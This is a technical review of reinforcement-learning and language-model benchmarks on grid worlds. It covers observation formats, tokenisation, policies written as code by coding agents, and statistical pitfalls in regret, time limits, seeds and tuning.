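Agentick's website presents PPO on pixels, a GPT model on text and a planner on arrays as a "Fair comparison" because they share tasks, seeds and metrics. In the paper, Berseth is more cautious, acknowledging that the observation formats don't carry equal information and that the agents differ in compute, supervision and type of input.

PPO trained 148 separate policies for a total of 296 million steps. GPT-5 mini took no practice steps, but it had already learned from other text and it received a description of the task. The fine-tuned model copied the oracle, the policy that defines a score of 1. Because these differences are large, the ranking compares whole methods and can't show whether reinforcement learning or language modelling suits grid worlds better.

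For PPO, Berseth shrinks the 512×512 colour picture to 84×84 pixels, converts it to greyscale and stacks four frames, as researchers do for Atari games. On an 11×11 board, each cell is then at most about eight pixels wide and four high. Many tasks use colour to tell objects apart, but the paper doesn't list the loss of colour as a limitation.

Under the usual greyscale formula, pure red and a green of about half brightness would be indistinguishable, because both come out at a brightness of 76 out of 255. Gold comes out at about 202, so an agent could still tell the gold key from the red one if the pictures use these shades. These are inferences from how greyscale conversion works.

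Losing colour may not matter in the KeyDoorPuzzle state above, because the red key lies behind the gold door and the agent can reach only one key at first. It is more likely to hurt in tasks like GraphColoring, where neighbouring nodes need different colours. But PPO scored higher than GPT-5 mini (0.191 against 0.131) in the reasoning category, which includes GraphColoring, so we can't tell from the scores how much the greyscale hurt PPO. Training PPO on colour pictures of a few tasks would show this.

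Berseth's finding that text grids beat prose rests on only four Qwen models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, since the commercial models saw only text grids. The prose also leaves out the walls, so the 0.047 lead of text grids over prose for Qwen3.5-4B may come from the missing information rather than the format. Testing a prose version that describes the walls would separate the two effects.

### Text against pictures

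Agentick can supply images to models that accept them, but Berseth has not yet tested any such model. Other researchers have compared text and image inputs on grids, with mixed results.

The best-known early benchmark is *BALROG* (2024), which gives language models six existing games, including BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks built on MiniGrid. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, a typical BabyAI observation in the text version mentions "a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward", which gives the key's exact position, unlike Agentick's prose. In 2024 several models did worse when they also received images. Epoch AI still takes scores from BALROG's leaderboard, but the models tested in 2024 are now several generations old. Berseth objects that BALROG doesn't vary the form of the observation systematically.

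In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) redrew four visual puzzles, including a maze and a sliding-block puzzle, in text characters and compared four models on the image and text versions. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with text as with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and hardly changed on the other two. The two open models struggled with both versions.

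On one VisGym puzzle, in which the player moves matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did much better with the picture than with text. The text version built large digits out of many small characters, with irregular shapes and spacing, and the models had trouble recognising them. VisGym's image condition also included some text, because the environment returned a text message when a move failed. Removing these messages lowered performance.

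Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, ran a cleaner comparison in November 2026. They gave seven models 225 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, both as images and as text grids with the same information. Only the sentence explaining the format differed between the prompts. They repeated the comparison on mazes without boxes. These are the success rates, in per cent, when the models made up to three moves at a time and then saw the new board:

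| Model | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Maze, image | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8 | 32.4 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.4 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 32.0 | 14.2 |

Whether the state is shown as text or as an image hardly matters for the two commercial models, but it matters a great deal for small open ones, and text is not always better. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solved more than twice as many mazes from images as from text.

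Zhang and colleagues then looked for the step at which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fails. The model correctly gave the row and column of a marked cell in 83.3% of text grids but only 23.3% of images. Accuracy on images rose to 75.4% when they printed row and column numbers along the border. The model's main problem was therefore counting rows and columns.

They confirmed this by training only the part of the model that processes images, using board-reading exercises. Success on Sokoban rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. On the maze, which the model had not trained on, the share of levels it solved with one complete plan rose from 13.8% to 67.1%.

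Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between the model's text and image scores grows from 7.6 points on Sokoban to 37.7 on the maze. They conclude that a hard planning task hides poor visual perception, since a model that can't solve the puzzle even from text has few points to lose when it switches to images. But the 7.6 comes from writing a complete plan in one reply, and the 37.7 from play with a new board every few moves. The gap is larger on the maze in both settings, but it grows from 7.6 to 35.1 points with complete plans and only from 26.6 to 37.7 with feedback.

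### Captions and written beliefs

Text can also accompany an image. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 visual environments, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on four tasks, with images alone and with images plus a caption describing the state. Captions helped on all four. On a longest-path task, the model made little progress with images alone but came close to the best possible return with captions added. No run used captions alone, so the results don't show whether the model still used the images when it had captions.

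Meng and colleagues also tested nine models without training on six MiniGrid tasks. The models received the tasks as images and had no memory of earlier steps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.9 on a scale with a maximum of 100, and the other eight scored below zero. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored exactly −16.7. A model gets this score if it earns 0 on five tasks and −1 on the sixth, and MiniGrid's Dynamic Obstacles gives −1 for a collision, so these five probably never reached a goal. GPT-5.2 scored 64.5 on three-dimensional rooms in the same study, so image input alone does not explain its failure on MiniGrid.

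In another kind of experiment the observation is always an image, and the model has to put what it sees into words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to write down the current state and predict the next one before each move. They compared three formats for these notes:

| Format of the model's notes | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.61 | 0.71 |
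| Grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Dictionary of coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The figures are success rates, and FrozenLake here has no slippery ice. Prose did best on both grids, the opposite of Berseth's result. The two studies differ in that Agentick's environment writes a text grid that is always correct, while a VAGEN model has to work out its grid from a picture, where one miscounted column makes the entry wrong. In prose, the model can just say that a box is to the right of the player, without giving its exact position. In a robot task that gave the model a list of object positions, the dictionary did slightly better than prose (0.94 against 0.91).

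### Images, memory and the length of a text grid

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games on 64×64 grids whose rules the player has to discover. Most earlier systems for it read each frame as rows of colour numbers. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gave the model pictures instead and built a harness around them. The score compares the number of actions taken with the number taken by people playing for the first time, and 100 is a perfect score.

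They added the parts of the harness one by one and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with each version:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Two files for the model's own notes | 70.05 |
| All past frames in storage, for the model to retrieve and enlarge | 94.10 |
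| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00 |

Some of the 34-point gap between text and images may come from other differences between the runs. Han and colleagues took the text score from published results and measured the image score in their own run. For the text score, they cite an OpenAI article whose title refers to two settings that tripled OpenAI's scores.

Han and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, putting text grids into the complete harness. The score stayed about the same, and the model took slightly more actions. The main difference was token use. A frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text and 308 as an image, and a full game took 71.9 million tokens with text and 30.7 million with images.

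These lengths may explain why the choice between text and images mattered so much more in the simple harness. The official harness sends up to seven frames after each action. At that rate, a context of 200,000 tokens, the model's limit here, fills up after about seven actions with text and about ninety with images. A model that reads text grids therefore loses the start of the game sooner. In the complete harness it can retrieve old frames, so the loss matters less. On an 11×11 board a text grid is short, and this disadvantage nearly disappears.

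VISTA also varied the images while keeping the game the same. Images of 256×256 pixels worked about as well as the default 512×512, but 128×128 images did worse. When Han and colleagues drew the games in three dimensions, the score fell from 99.00 to 84.12 and the model needed 20,640 actions, more than the 17,135 that people needed on the ordinary version.

This evidence has two limits. The complete harness lets the model read exact colour values, so it doesn't rely on vision alone. The public games also came out before the models did, so Han and colleagues can't rule out that the games were in the training data.

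### Why the form of a text grid matters

A tokeniser cuts a text grid into tokens before a language model receives it, and the tokens need not match the cells. The top row of Colosseum's image matrix for the four by four board is 2 0 0 3, and the next is 0 1 0 0. If the rows are written without spaces, a tokeniser that groups digits in threes would split them into "200", "3" and "010", "0". Each row's first three cells then share a token, so the model needs information about the digits in each token to determine which cell is above which.

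*ASCIIEval* (2024), a benchmark of pictures made of text characters, shows a tokeniser cutting a picture of a small dog into 13 irregular pieces, which destroys its vertical alignment. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes laying out grids of digits differently for each family of models. The LLaMA tokeniser gave one token per cell when the digits had no spaces between them, whereas the older OpenAI models needed a space before each digit. For OpenAI's chat models of the time, no layout could guarantee one token per cell.

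One token per cell isn't always best, though. In a test with a single X in a field of dots, *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) found that models did better without spaces between the dots. The tokeniser could then merge as many as 32 dots into one token, which left less to count and made the X stand out. Merging probably helps when most of the grid is empty and hurts when every cell matters, as in a maze.

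Models have similar trouble with shapes in pictures, and do better when the cells contain text. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested three families of models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on finding the filled cells in images of grids. It scored them by F1, which is 100% only if a model finds every filled cell and names no others. The models scored about 29 to 39% when the filled cells were drawn as plain squares, and about 63 to 84% when they were drawn as text characters. When the researchers printed a 0 or a 1 inside the squares, Claude and Gemini found every filled cell on the sparsest grid.

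Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, kept the tokeniser from merging cells by writing MiniGrid boards with one token per cell. GPT-OSS-20B was given the whole board and moved in the four compass directions. Its share of optimal moves still fell as the boards grew from 7×7 to 15×15 and as the walls became denser, so tokenisation accounts for only part of the difficulty of a text grid.

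Even with one token per cell, horizontal neighbours are one token apart, while vertical neighbours are a full row apart, which could make vertical moves harder to plan. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change when they swapped the rows and columns of each board, but this test could easily miss such an effect. If the random boards are as likely to have long vertical paths as long horizontal ones, swapping makes some boards harder and others easier, and the average stays the same. Counting errors separately for vertical and horizontal moves would be a better check.

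## Policies written from MiniGrid's source code

In Agentick a language model reads the board and chooses every move. It could instead write a program that plays without it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Lost in the Grid*, tried this in November on MiniGrid, BabyAI and several other benchmarks in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read files and write and run programs, with the model GPT-6 Astra. Codex solved every MiniGrid task they set, in every run.

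### What the agent reads and what the policy sees

Each Codex session started with a task description, documentation of the observation and action formats, the environment's source code and a command for running test episodes. After a test, Codex could inspect the scores and the recorded observations, actions and rewards, then rewrite its program. It was not allowed to train a model or load trained weights. It could use up to 1,600 episodes on each task and stop early once a program succeeded in all 100 validation episodes.

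The finished program receives only what the reinforcement learning agents receive, which is the default 7×7 view and the mission text in one flat vector. It can remember earlier observations from the same episode, but it can't call the language model or look up the true state.

To compare sample efficiency, Zhang and colleagues counted environment steps until a policy succeeded in 80% of episodes. For Codex, the count includes failed tests, earlier versions of the program and the 100-episode validation that first reached the target, but reading code adds no steps. They tested the baselines on 20 episodes after every 100,000 training steps and counted only the training steps up to the first test that reached 80%. They ran three independent Codex sessions and three seeds of each baseline. Each Codex session covered all four MiniGrid tasks, so it could reuse what it had worked out about the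 encoding, while the baselines learned each task from scratch.

### Results on MiniGrid and BabyAI

One baseline was DQN. The other was DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and practises inside it. Both trained for 10 million steps. The table gives the average number of steps to the target, with the number of successful runs in brackets:

| Task | Codex with source code | DreamerV3 | DQN |
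|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 1,789 (3) | 400,000 (3) | Never |
| FourRooms | 3,651 (3) | 3,100,000 (3) | Never |
| Dynamic Obstacles, 8×8 | 1,643 (3) | 3,500,000 (1) | 533,333 (3) |
| Memory | 1,221 (3) | Never | Never |

On DoorKey, DreamerV3 needed over 200 times as many steps as Codex, but the two step counts measure different things. Codex's total of 1,789 steps includes at least 100 whole episodes, so an episode took at most 18 steps on average. Most of that total probably came from the final check of a program that already worked.

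Codex could not run the BabyAI environment during development. The six tasks range from walking to a red ball to carrying out several instructions in order. The baselines learned from 2,000 expert episodes per task, and the best of them, Decision Transformer, averaged 65%. Codex averaged 99.3% with the source code and the same episodes, and reached 100% on all six tasks with the source code alone.

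### Other views, and no source code

Zhang and colleagues also ran the MiniGrid programs, unchanged, with a 5×5 view and with the full board. Success fell from 100% to 0% on DoorKey and Memory, and to between 0% and 11% on the other two tasks. The smaller view gives a shorter vector, and the full board doesn't turn with the agent, so the programs read the wrong numbers. Codex then revised each program once from the source code, without running anything. Success returned to 100% everywhere except in FourRooms with the 5×5 view, where it was 98.7%. These programs depend on their encoding as much as a trained network does, but adapting them took no interaction with the environment.

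For BabyAI, Codex wrote a separate program for each view size. On GoToSeq, which asks the agent to visit several objects in order, Codex's programs succeeded in every episode with both 7×7 and 3×3 views. The average episode took 60 steps with the 7×7 view and 136 with the 3×3 view.

In another test, Codex had only the task descriptions, the documentation and feedback from its own test episodes, and it still reached 100% on all four MiniGrid tasks without the source code. Access to the code shortened the average route in FourRooms from 34.4 actions to 28.4. Each inner wall there has exactly one gap, so a program written with this knowledge can treat the rest of a wall as solid once it has found the gap. However, the two conditions used different boards, and the best session without the code averaged 29.1 actions, better than one of the three sessions with it. Reading the code also roughly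 doubled the cost per task, from $0.47 to $0.91.

Codex therefore did not need MiniGrid's source code. It could have learned the rules from the documentation or from its test episodes, or GPT-6 Astra may have already known them, since MiniGrid has been public for years.

### What is left to measure

Anyone who knows the rules of a small grid world can solve it. The best policy for the four by four board took ten rounds of arithmetic to compute, and an agent that did this before its first episode would have no regret. Theoretical lower bounds on regret apply to agents that have to learn the transitions. Likewise, measurements of exploration and sample efficiency are meaningful only if the agent starts without the rules.

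The usual difficulty parameters also lose much of their effect on success rates. Codex scored 100% on DoorKey with and without intermediate rewards. Its program for the 8×8 Dynamic Obstacles board succeeded in 84% of episodes on a 16×16 board and in fewer than 20% on small boards with random starting positions, but after one revision based on the source code it reached 100% on all of them. The number of actions still varied with difficulty, as in GoToSeq and FourRooms, so experimenters who include such agents should report path lengths as well as success rates.

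Knowing the rules helps less when a good policy is hard to derive from them. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, Codex needed about 530,000 steps to reach the target, not far below PPO's 633,000. When it wrote robot controllers from recorded data, it scored an average of 59.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 80.6 for the best baseline.

### Were the baselines strong?

DQN is a weak choice for these tasks because it has no memory and explores by moving at random. Its final success rate on the Memory task was 22%. Guessing between the two objects would give 50%, so it must often have failed to reach either one. Zhang and colleagues also trained it on DoorKey with extra rewards for approaching the key, the door and the goal. It still solved only 12% of episodes, which suggests that exploration was not its only problem.

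PPO can do better on the same 8×8 board, but its results depend on the settings. In a DoorKey experiment in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO saw the whole board and almost never succeeded without an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. With the bonus, average success ranged from 1% to 26%, depending on the capacity of the policy network. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) started its experiments from a PPO tuned on this board with one key. All the methods it compared learned the task quickly, although some also use symbolic knowledge of the task.

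A tuned baseline would therefore be a fairer comparison than DQN. It would narrow the gap but not close it, because Codex needed almost no steps beyond those used to confirm that its program worked.

### Rules the model may already know

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models already know about a benchmark. Coding agents wrote policies for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game on a grid, without the simulator's source code or internet access. The models were separately asked to name and reconstruct the six published layouts. Two Claude models named all six, GPT-6 Astra named none, and no model reconstructed a layout exactly. Yet GPT-6 Astra's policies worked better with independently written partners than any trained baseline's did, and the agents also did well on two new layouts.

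Chirra and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the results, but they did not try to isolate the contribution of pretraining. Their quiz is also a limited test, since a model could have learned how Overcooked works without learning the layouts' names.

Leaving the benchmark's name out of the prompt does not guarantee that a model won't recognise it. The ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, written as grids of integers. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours that the integers stand for, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. MiniGrid's codes, such as (2, 5, 0) for a grey wall, are probably just as easy to recognise. Published papers can also reveal a game's rules. According to *GlyphBench* (2026), the agent SPRING played Crafter in 2023 with knowledge extracted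 from the paper that introduced the game.

On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra may not need to remember anything. It scored 62.7% on hidden games that come without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that can do this might also work out DoorKey from the documentation and a few test episodes. The MiniGrid results are compatible with either explanation.

### Shuffled actions and random rules

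DeepSea already shuffles its two actions in every cell, but this does little to slow an agent that knows the rules. It knows to go right at every step, so it only has to learn which action moves it right in each of the N cells on the diagonal. If it guesses wrong in one of them, it loses that episode but learns the answer. At N = 50 it fails 25 times on average and at most 50, whereas an agent that systematically tries every action in every cell may need 2,550 episodes. If the agent that knows the rules can also read the seed, it can compute the shuffle and never fail.

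Shuffling mainly harms deep agents, which lose much of their ability to generalise across cells. Using the same shuffle for the whole board avoids this, but an informed agent would work out the shuffle within a few moves.

Drawing the rules at random in each episode is a stronger remedy. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode on the four by four board decides which pair of opposite corners gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, and the agent can't see the result. An agent that has read the code still has to explore. Its best plan is to walk to the nearest corner, stay there if the reward is 1, and otherwise cross to a neighbouring corner. Its return is 9.1 or 6.3 depending on the toss, an average of 7.7, compared with 8.65 for an agent that knows the result.

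This remedy puts agents without memory at a large disadvantage. A fixed policy that depends only on the current cell can't respond to whether a corner has just given a reward, so the best such policy stays in the nearest corner and averages 4.6. If the experimenter tosses the coin once per run, agents without memory can learn the answer over many episodes. But then the informed agent loses an average of 0.95 in the first episode and nothing after that.

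A benchmark can also use rules that contradict prior knowledge. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) contains 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents can't read the source code, and in half of the games the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same. To check that improvement came from experience, Li and colleagues included agents that forgot everything after each episode. Between the first and last episodes, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points with no memory of earlier episodes and 16.9 points with full records of them.

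The researchers had to design all 20 games by hand, and agents play each one for only five or ten episodes, far too few for DQN to learn. The games will also lose their novelty, because the paper's appendix explains the rules and later models may train on it. Before release, *OmniGameArena* (2026) searched the web for its games' names and rules, then tested whether models could describe the mechanics from screenshots. Such checks need repeating for every new model.

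### Hidden tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps most of ARC-AGI-3 secret. Of its 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 are for a competition. This is expensive, since the foundation set up its own game studio and had ten people try each game. Testing a single model is also expensive, and the foundation spent $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's run.

Keeping some games hidden also limits who can do research on them. According to *Schema* (2026), the hidden sets aren't available for general academic use. Competition entries run offline on one GPU for at most nine hours, which rules out commercial models (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Many researchers therefore use the public games, where high scores are harder to interpret. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov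 got GPT-5.6 Sol to complete every public level, but notes that the model was released after the games and that the result shows only that the public set is saturated.

Hidden games guard against memorised rules, but they don't stay hard, and scores still depend on the setup. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026. Elias Mercer (2026) reported in EconoTimes that by October GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another.

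Experimenters also need to open a test environment, change one setting and compute the best possible return, which they can't do if the environment is kept secret.

### Reporting what each agent knew

An easier remedy is to leave the environment unchanged and report informed agents separately. The ARC Prize Foundation has an official leaderboard for models not specially prepared for its games, and a community leaderboard for everything else. It doesn't normally verify the community scores. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), coding agents that write and revise policies compete only with each other, under the same episode budget.

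An experimenter can also adjust difficulty by changing how much the model is told about the task beforehand. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the language model receives one of four descriptions of a grid task. The first is blank, the second contains only "10x10 grid", and the fourth fully describes the walls, the goal and the starting positions. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model also writes policies as code. Its MiniGrid prompt would rank near the top of such a scale because it includes the code for the goal tile and the rule that the agent must face a key to pick it up.

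Testing several levels of information multiplies the number of runs, but four levels, four tasks and three sessions make only 48 runs on MiniGrid, which would cost less than $50 at the prices Zhang and colleagues paid. The harder problem is that the model's pretraining is the same at every level, so the comparison can show how much each extra piece of information helps, but not how the model would do if its pretraining data had not included MiniGrid.

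## Ranking agents across grid worlds: what the Colosseum results reveal

A ranking can mislead even when no agent knows the rules in advance. Colosseum's benchmark shows how, because Conserva and Rauber published both the scores and the number of runs that finished in time.

### Nine agents on eighty environments

The tabular agents are PSRL and Q-learning, each in an episodic and a non-episodic version, and UCRL2, which runs only in the non-episodic environments. The four deep agents, all from bsuite, are DQN, bootstrapped DQN (BootDQN), an actor-critic agent that trains a policy and a value estimate together, and a version of it with a recurrent network (ActorCriticRNN).

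Each agent had 20 seeds per environment and 500,000 steps per run, within ten minutes for a tabular agent and forty for a deep one. An agent that ran out of time stopped learning and played its last best policy for the remaining steps. These are the mean normalised regrets, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst:

| List of 20 environments | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 | ActorCritic | ActorCriticRNN | BootDQN | DQN |
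|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic, ergodic | 0.81 | 0.30 | – | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Episodic, communicating | 0.83 | 0.35 | – | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Non-episodic, ergodic | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Non-episodic, communicating | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

PSRL beats Q-learning in the first three rows and loses clearly in the fourth. The two non-episodic rows use the same versions of both algorithms, so the reversal between those rows comes from the environments or how the experiment treats them.

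DQN has the lowest regret in every row, but it had four times as much computing time as the tabular agents. Conserva and Rauber also gave the deep agents only one kind of observation, a fixed code that clearly identifies the state, such as its coordinates, so that the encoding would not add difficulty. The ranking of the four deep agents may hold only for this kind of input, since in Pharos DQN solved a small lake from vectors but failed on it from images. The input also gave ActorCriticRNN no need for memory, which may be why it did worse than the version without recurrence in every row.

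### What the normalised regret hides

For an episodic task, the normalised regret of a policy is

(V\* − V) / (V\* − V⁻),

where V\* is the value of the best policy, V that of the agent's policy and V⁻ that of the worst possible policy. Non-episodic tasks use the average reward per step instead.

On the four by four board, the worst policy walks to the nearest bad corner, stays there and earns 0.15, while the best earns 8.65. An agent that never moves has a normalised regret of 0.90 and random play has 0.81, so a score of 0.8 on a board like this can mean that the agent learned nothing. In MG-Empty, where by default only the goal gives a reward, random play earns almost nothing and its regret is close to 1. The mean over a list therefore combines environments in which an agent that learned nothing would score differently. Agentick avoids this by setting random play to zero. Conserva and Rauber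 plot a random agent's regret but leave it out of their tables.

The score also doesn't show when the agent learned. An agent that plays the worst policy for 250,000 steps and the best one from then on scores 0.5, as does an agent whose performance stays halfway between the two throughout.

The least obvious problem is which policy the regret refers to. Regret normally counts the policy that the agent follows, exploration included. Colosseum instead scores the agent's best guess at a good policy, every 100 steps, so exploration costs nothing. On a small lake in the non-episodic communicating list, where all 20 runs of each agent finished, the difference is large:

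| Agent | Reward collected (0 to 1) | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| PSRL | 0.19 | 0.01 |

PSRL ties with UCRL2 on regret but ranks last on the reward collected during the run. It had found an excellent policy but still spent most of the run exploring.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind of measurement offline and the second online. They list drawing online conclusions from offline scores as a common error in the field. An offline score suits an experimenter who only wants a good final policy, but it is a poor guide to the performance of an agent that has to earn reward while it learns.

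Some protocols inflate an agent's scores even more. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the published Atari scores of the agent CURL were based on the maximum reached in testing instead of the score at the end of training. When they scored an older agent, DER, the same way, its results were far above CURL's published ones.

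### Ten minutes of computing

The time limit accounts for most of PSRL's poor scores in the non-episodic lists. In 11 of these 40 environments, all 20 of its runs finished. In the other 29, none did. Splitting the environments this way gives the following mean regrets:

| Non-episodic environments | PSRL | Q-learning | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 that PSRL finished | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| The 29 that it did not | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

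PSRL is the best tabular agent in the first group and the worst in the second. It finished its runs on 7 environments in the ergodic list and 4 in the communicating one, and its average mostly reflects how many runs it finished. Those 11 environments are mostly small, though, and PSRL might have done worse on the large ones even with unlimited time.

The non-episodic PSRL needs a lot of computation because its worst-case guarantee requires a form of optimistic sampling. According to Conserva and Rauber, the interrupted runs typically stopped before step 10,000, when the agent's policy was about as good as random play. Runs that stopped this early took more than 60 milliseconds per step, and at that pace 500,000 steps would take over eight hours.

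Running out of time doesn't always raise an agent's regret. UCRL2 also failed to finish any run on a 20 by 20 SimpleGrid, but its regret there was 0.00 because it already had a near-perfect policy when it stopped. Q-learning finished every run in the communicating list but none in eight environments of the ergodic list, so the time limit may also have contributed to its high average regret on the ergodic list.

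BootDQN trains many networks at once, and in every environment at least one of its runs exceeded the forty-minute time limit. In bsuite it was the only agent that did well on DeepSea. In Colosseum's two episodic DeepSea grids without random moves, it scored 0.17 and 0.28, worse than DQN's 0.05 and 0.21 (lower is better). Conserva and Rauber attribute this to the time limit. The observations also differ, since bsuite gives one-hot vectors and Colosseum gave coordinates. Running BootDQN without the limit would show how much each difference matters.

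A time limit is reasonable for someone choosing an agent for a given machine. But it makes the ranking depend on that machine and on how efficient the code is, and PSRL's theoretical guarantee is only that it needs few steps. A table could report the score after a fixed number of steps and the computing time separately, instead of combining them in a single figure as Colosseum does.

Measuring budgets in episodes causes a similar problem. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and then plays almost perfectly. Another agent reaches the goal in its first 100 steps and improves gradually. Plotted by episode, the first agent seems to learn much faster, although it used about a hundred times as much experience in the first episode. Even when budgets are measured in steps, shortening the experiment on Atari changes the ranking of algorithms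 dramatically.

### How many seeds

On one MG-Empty grid without random moves, PSRL's mean regret was 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is what one success and nineteen complete failures would give. On another, the mean was 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.50, which fits eight successes and twelve failures, with no run scoring near 0.60.

A researcher who ran only a few seeds would often have missed this. If one run in twenty succeeds, five runs will all fail 77% of the time. If 40% succeed, three runs will all have the same outcome 28% of the time, and the researcher would report that the agent either reliably succeeds or reliably fails.

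Suppose that an agent fails in all n runs. A true success rate of p would produce this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

In a comparison with programs written by Codex, DreamerV3 never solved MiniGrid's Memory task in three runs. This is weak evidence that it can't, because an agent with no successes in three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). The limit falls to 45% with no successes in five runs and 14% with none in 20. By the same calculation, Codex's three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

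Rare failures are just as easy to miss as rare successes. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN fails badly in about 5% of runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. A set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and the usual confidence intervals are then narrow and wrong. They needed about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the mean.

Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results to see what researchers using fewer runs would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but the median score became reliable only with 50 to 100. On a separate benchmark, they estimated that one algorithm, published as an improvement on another, had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen task.

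A mean needs an interval, and the kind of interval matters. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the mean is and shrinks as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval covers a chosen share of the individual runs, say 90%, and doesn't shrink to nothing, because the runs really do differ. UCRL2's regret on one MG-Rooms grid was 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.47. The usual formula puts the mean within 0.22 of that figure for 20 seeds. With the same spread, five seeds would give ±0.58 and three seeds ±1.17, which is wider than the whole scale. (The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which these runs don't have, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

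Pairing runs reduces the number needed to compare two agents. If both agents play the same layouts from the same starting positions, some of the luck affects them equally and cancels in the difference. For two agents with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between paired scores, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this is a fifth of the variance for independent runs, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision. The experimenter has to seed the environment and the agent separately, as Patterson and colleagues recommend. With one shared seed, two networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers before the first episode and then start from different positions.

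### Tuning

Conserva and Rauber tuned each agent once for the entire Colosseum benchmark. They drew 50 random settings per agent, tried them on 84 randomly generated environments (12 from each family except MG-DoorKey) and kept the setting with the lowest average regret. The scores therefore show how well one setting carries over to other environments of the same families. In their study of hardness measures, they tuned agents separately for each environment, so those results show how each agent does at its best.

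An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other, so results from the two kinds of tuning don't belong in the same table.

The time limit used in tuning may have hurt the slow agents. Tuning allowed 20 minutes for up to 200,000 steps, or 6 milliseconds per step, while the benchmark allowed the tabular agents 1.2 milliseconds per step. If the 20 minutes applied to each run, tuning could have favoured settings that were far too slow for the benchmark.

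Tuning also inflates scores by chance. Suppose 50 settings are all equally good, a run's regret has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the experimenter tries each setting with three seeds. The best of the 50 averages will look about 0.39 better than it really is. With five settings, the gap is about 0.20. An agent with 50 trials would therefore seem to beat an equally good agent with five. The standard remedy is to give every agent the same number of trials, run the chosen setting again with new seeds, and report only those new runs. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable start but point out that it still ignores the chance of having picked the wrong setting.

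In 2020, Jordan and colleagues proposed a method that treats an algorithm's settings as unknown and draws them at random. An algorithm that works only with a narrow range of settings then gets widely varying scores, so the results reflect its need for tuning.

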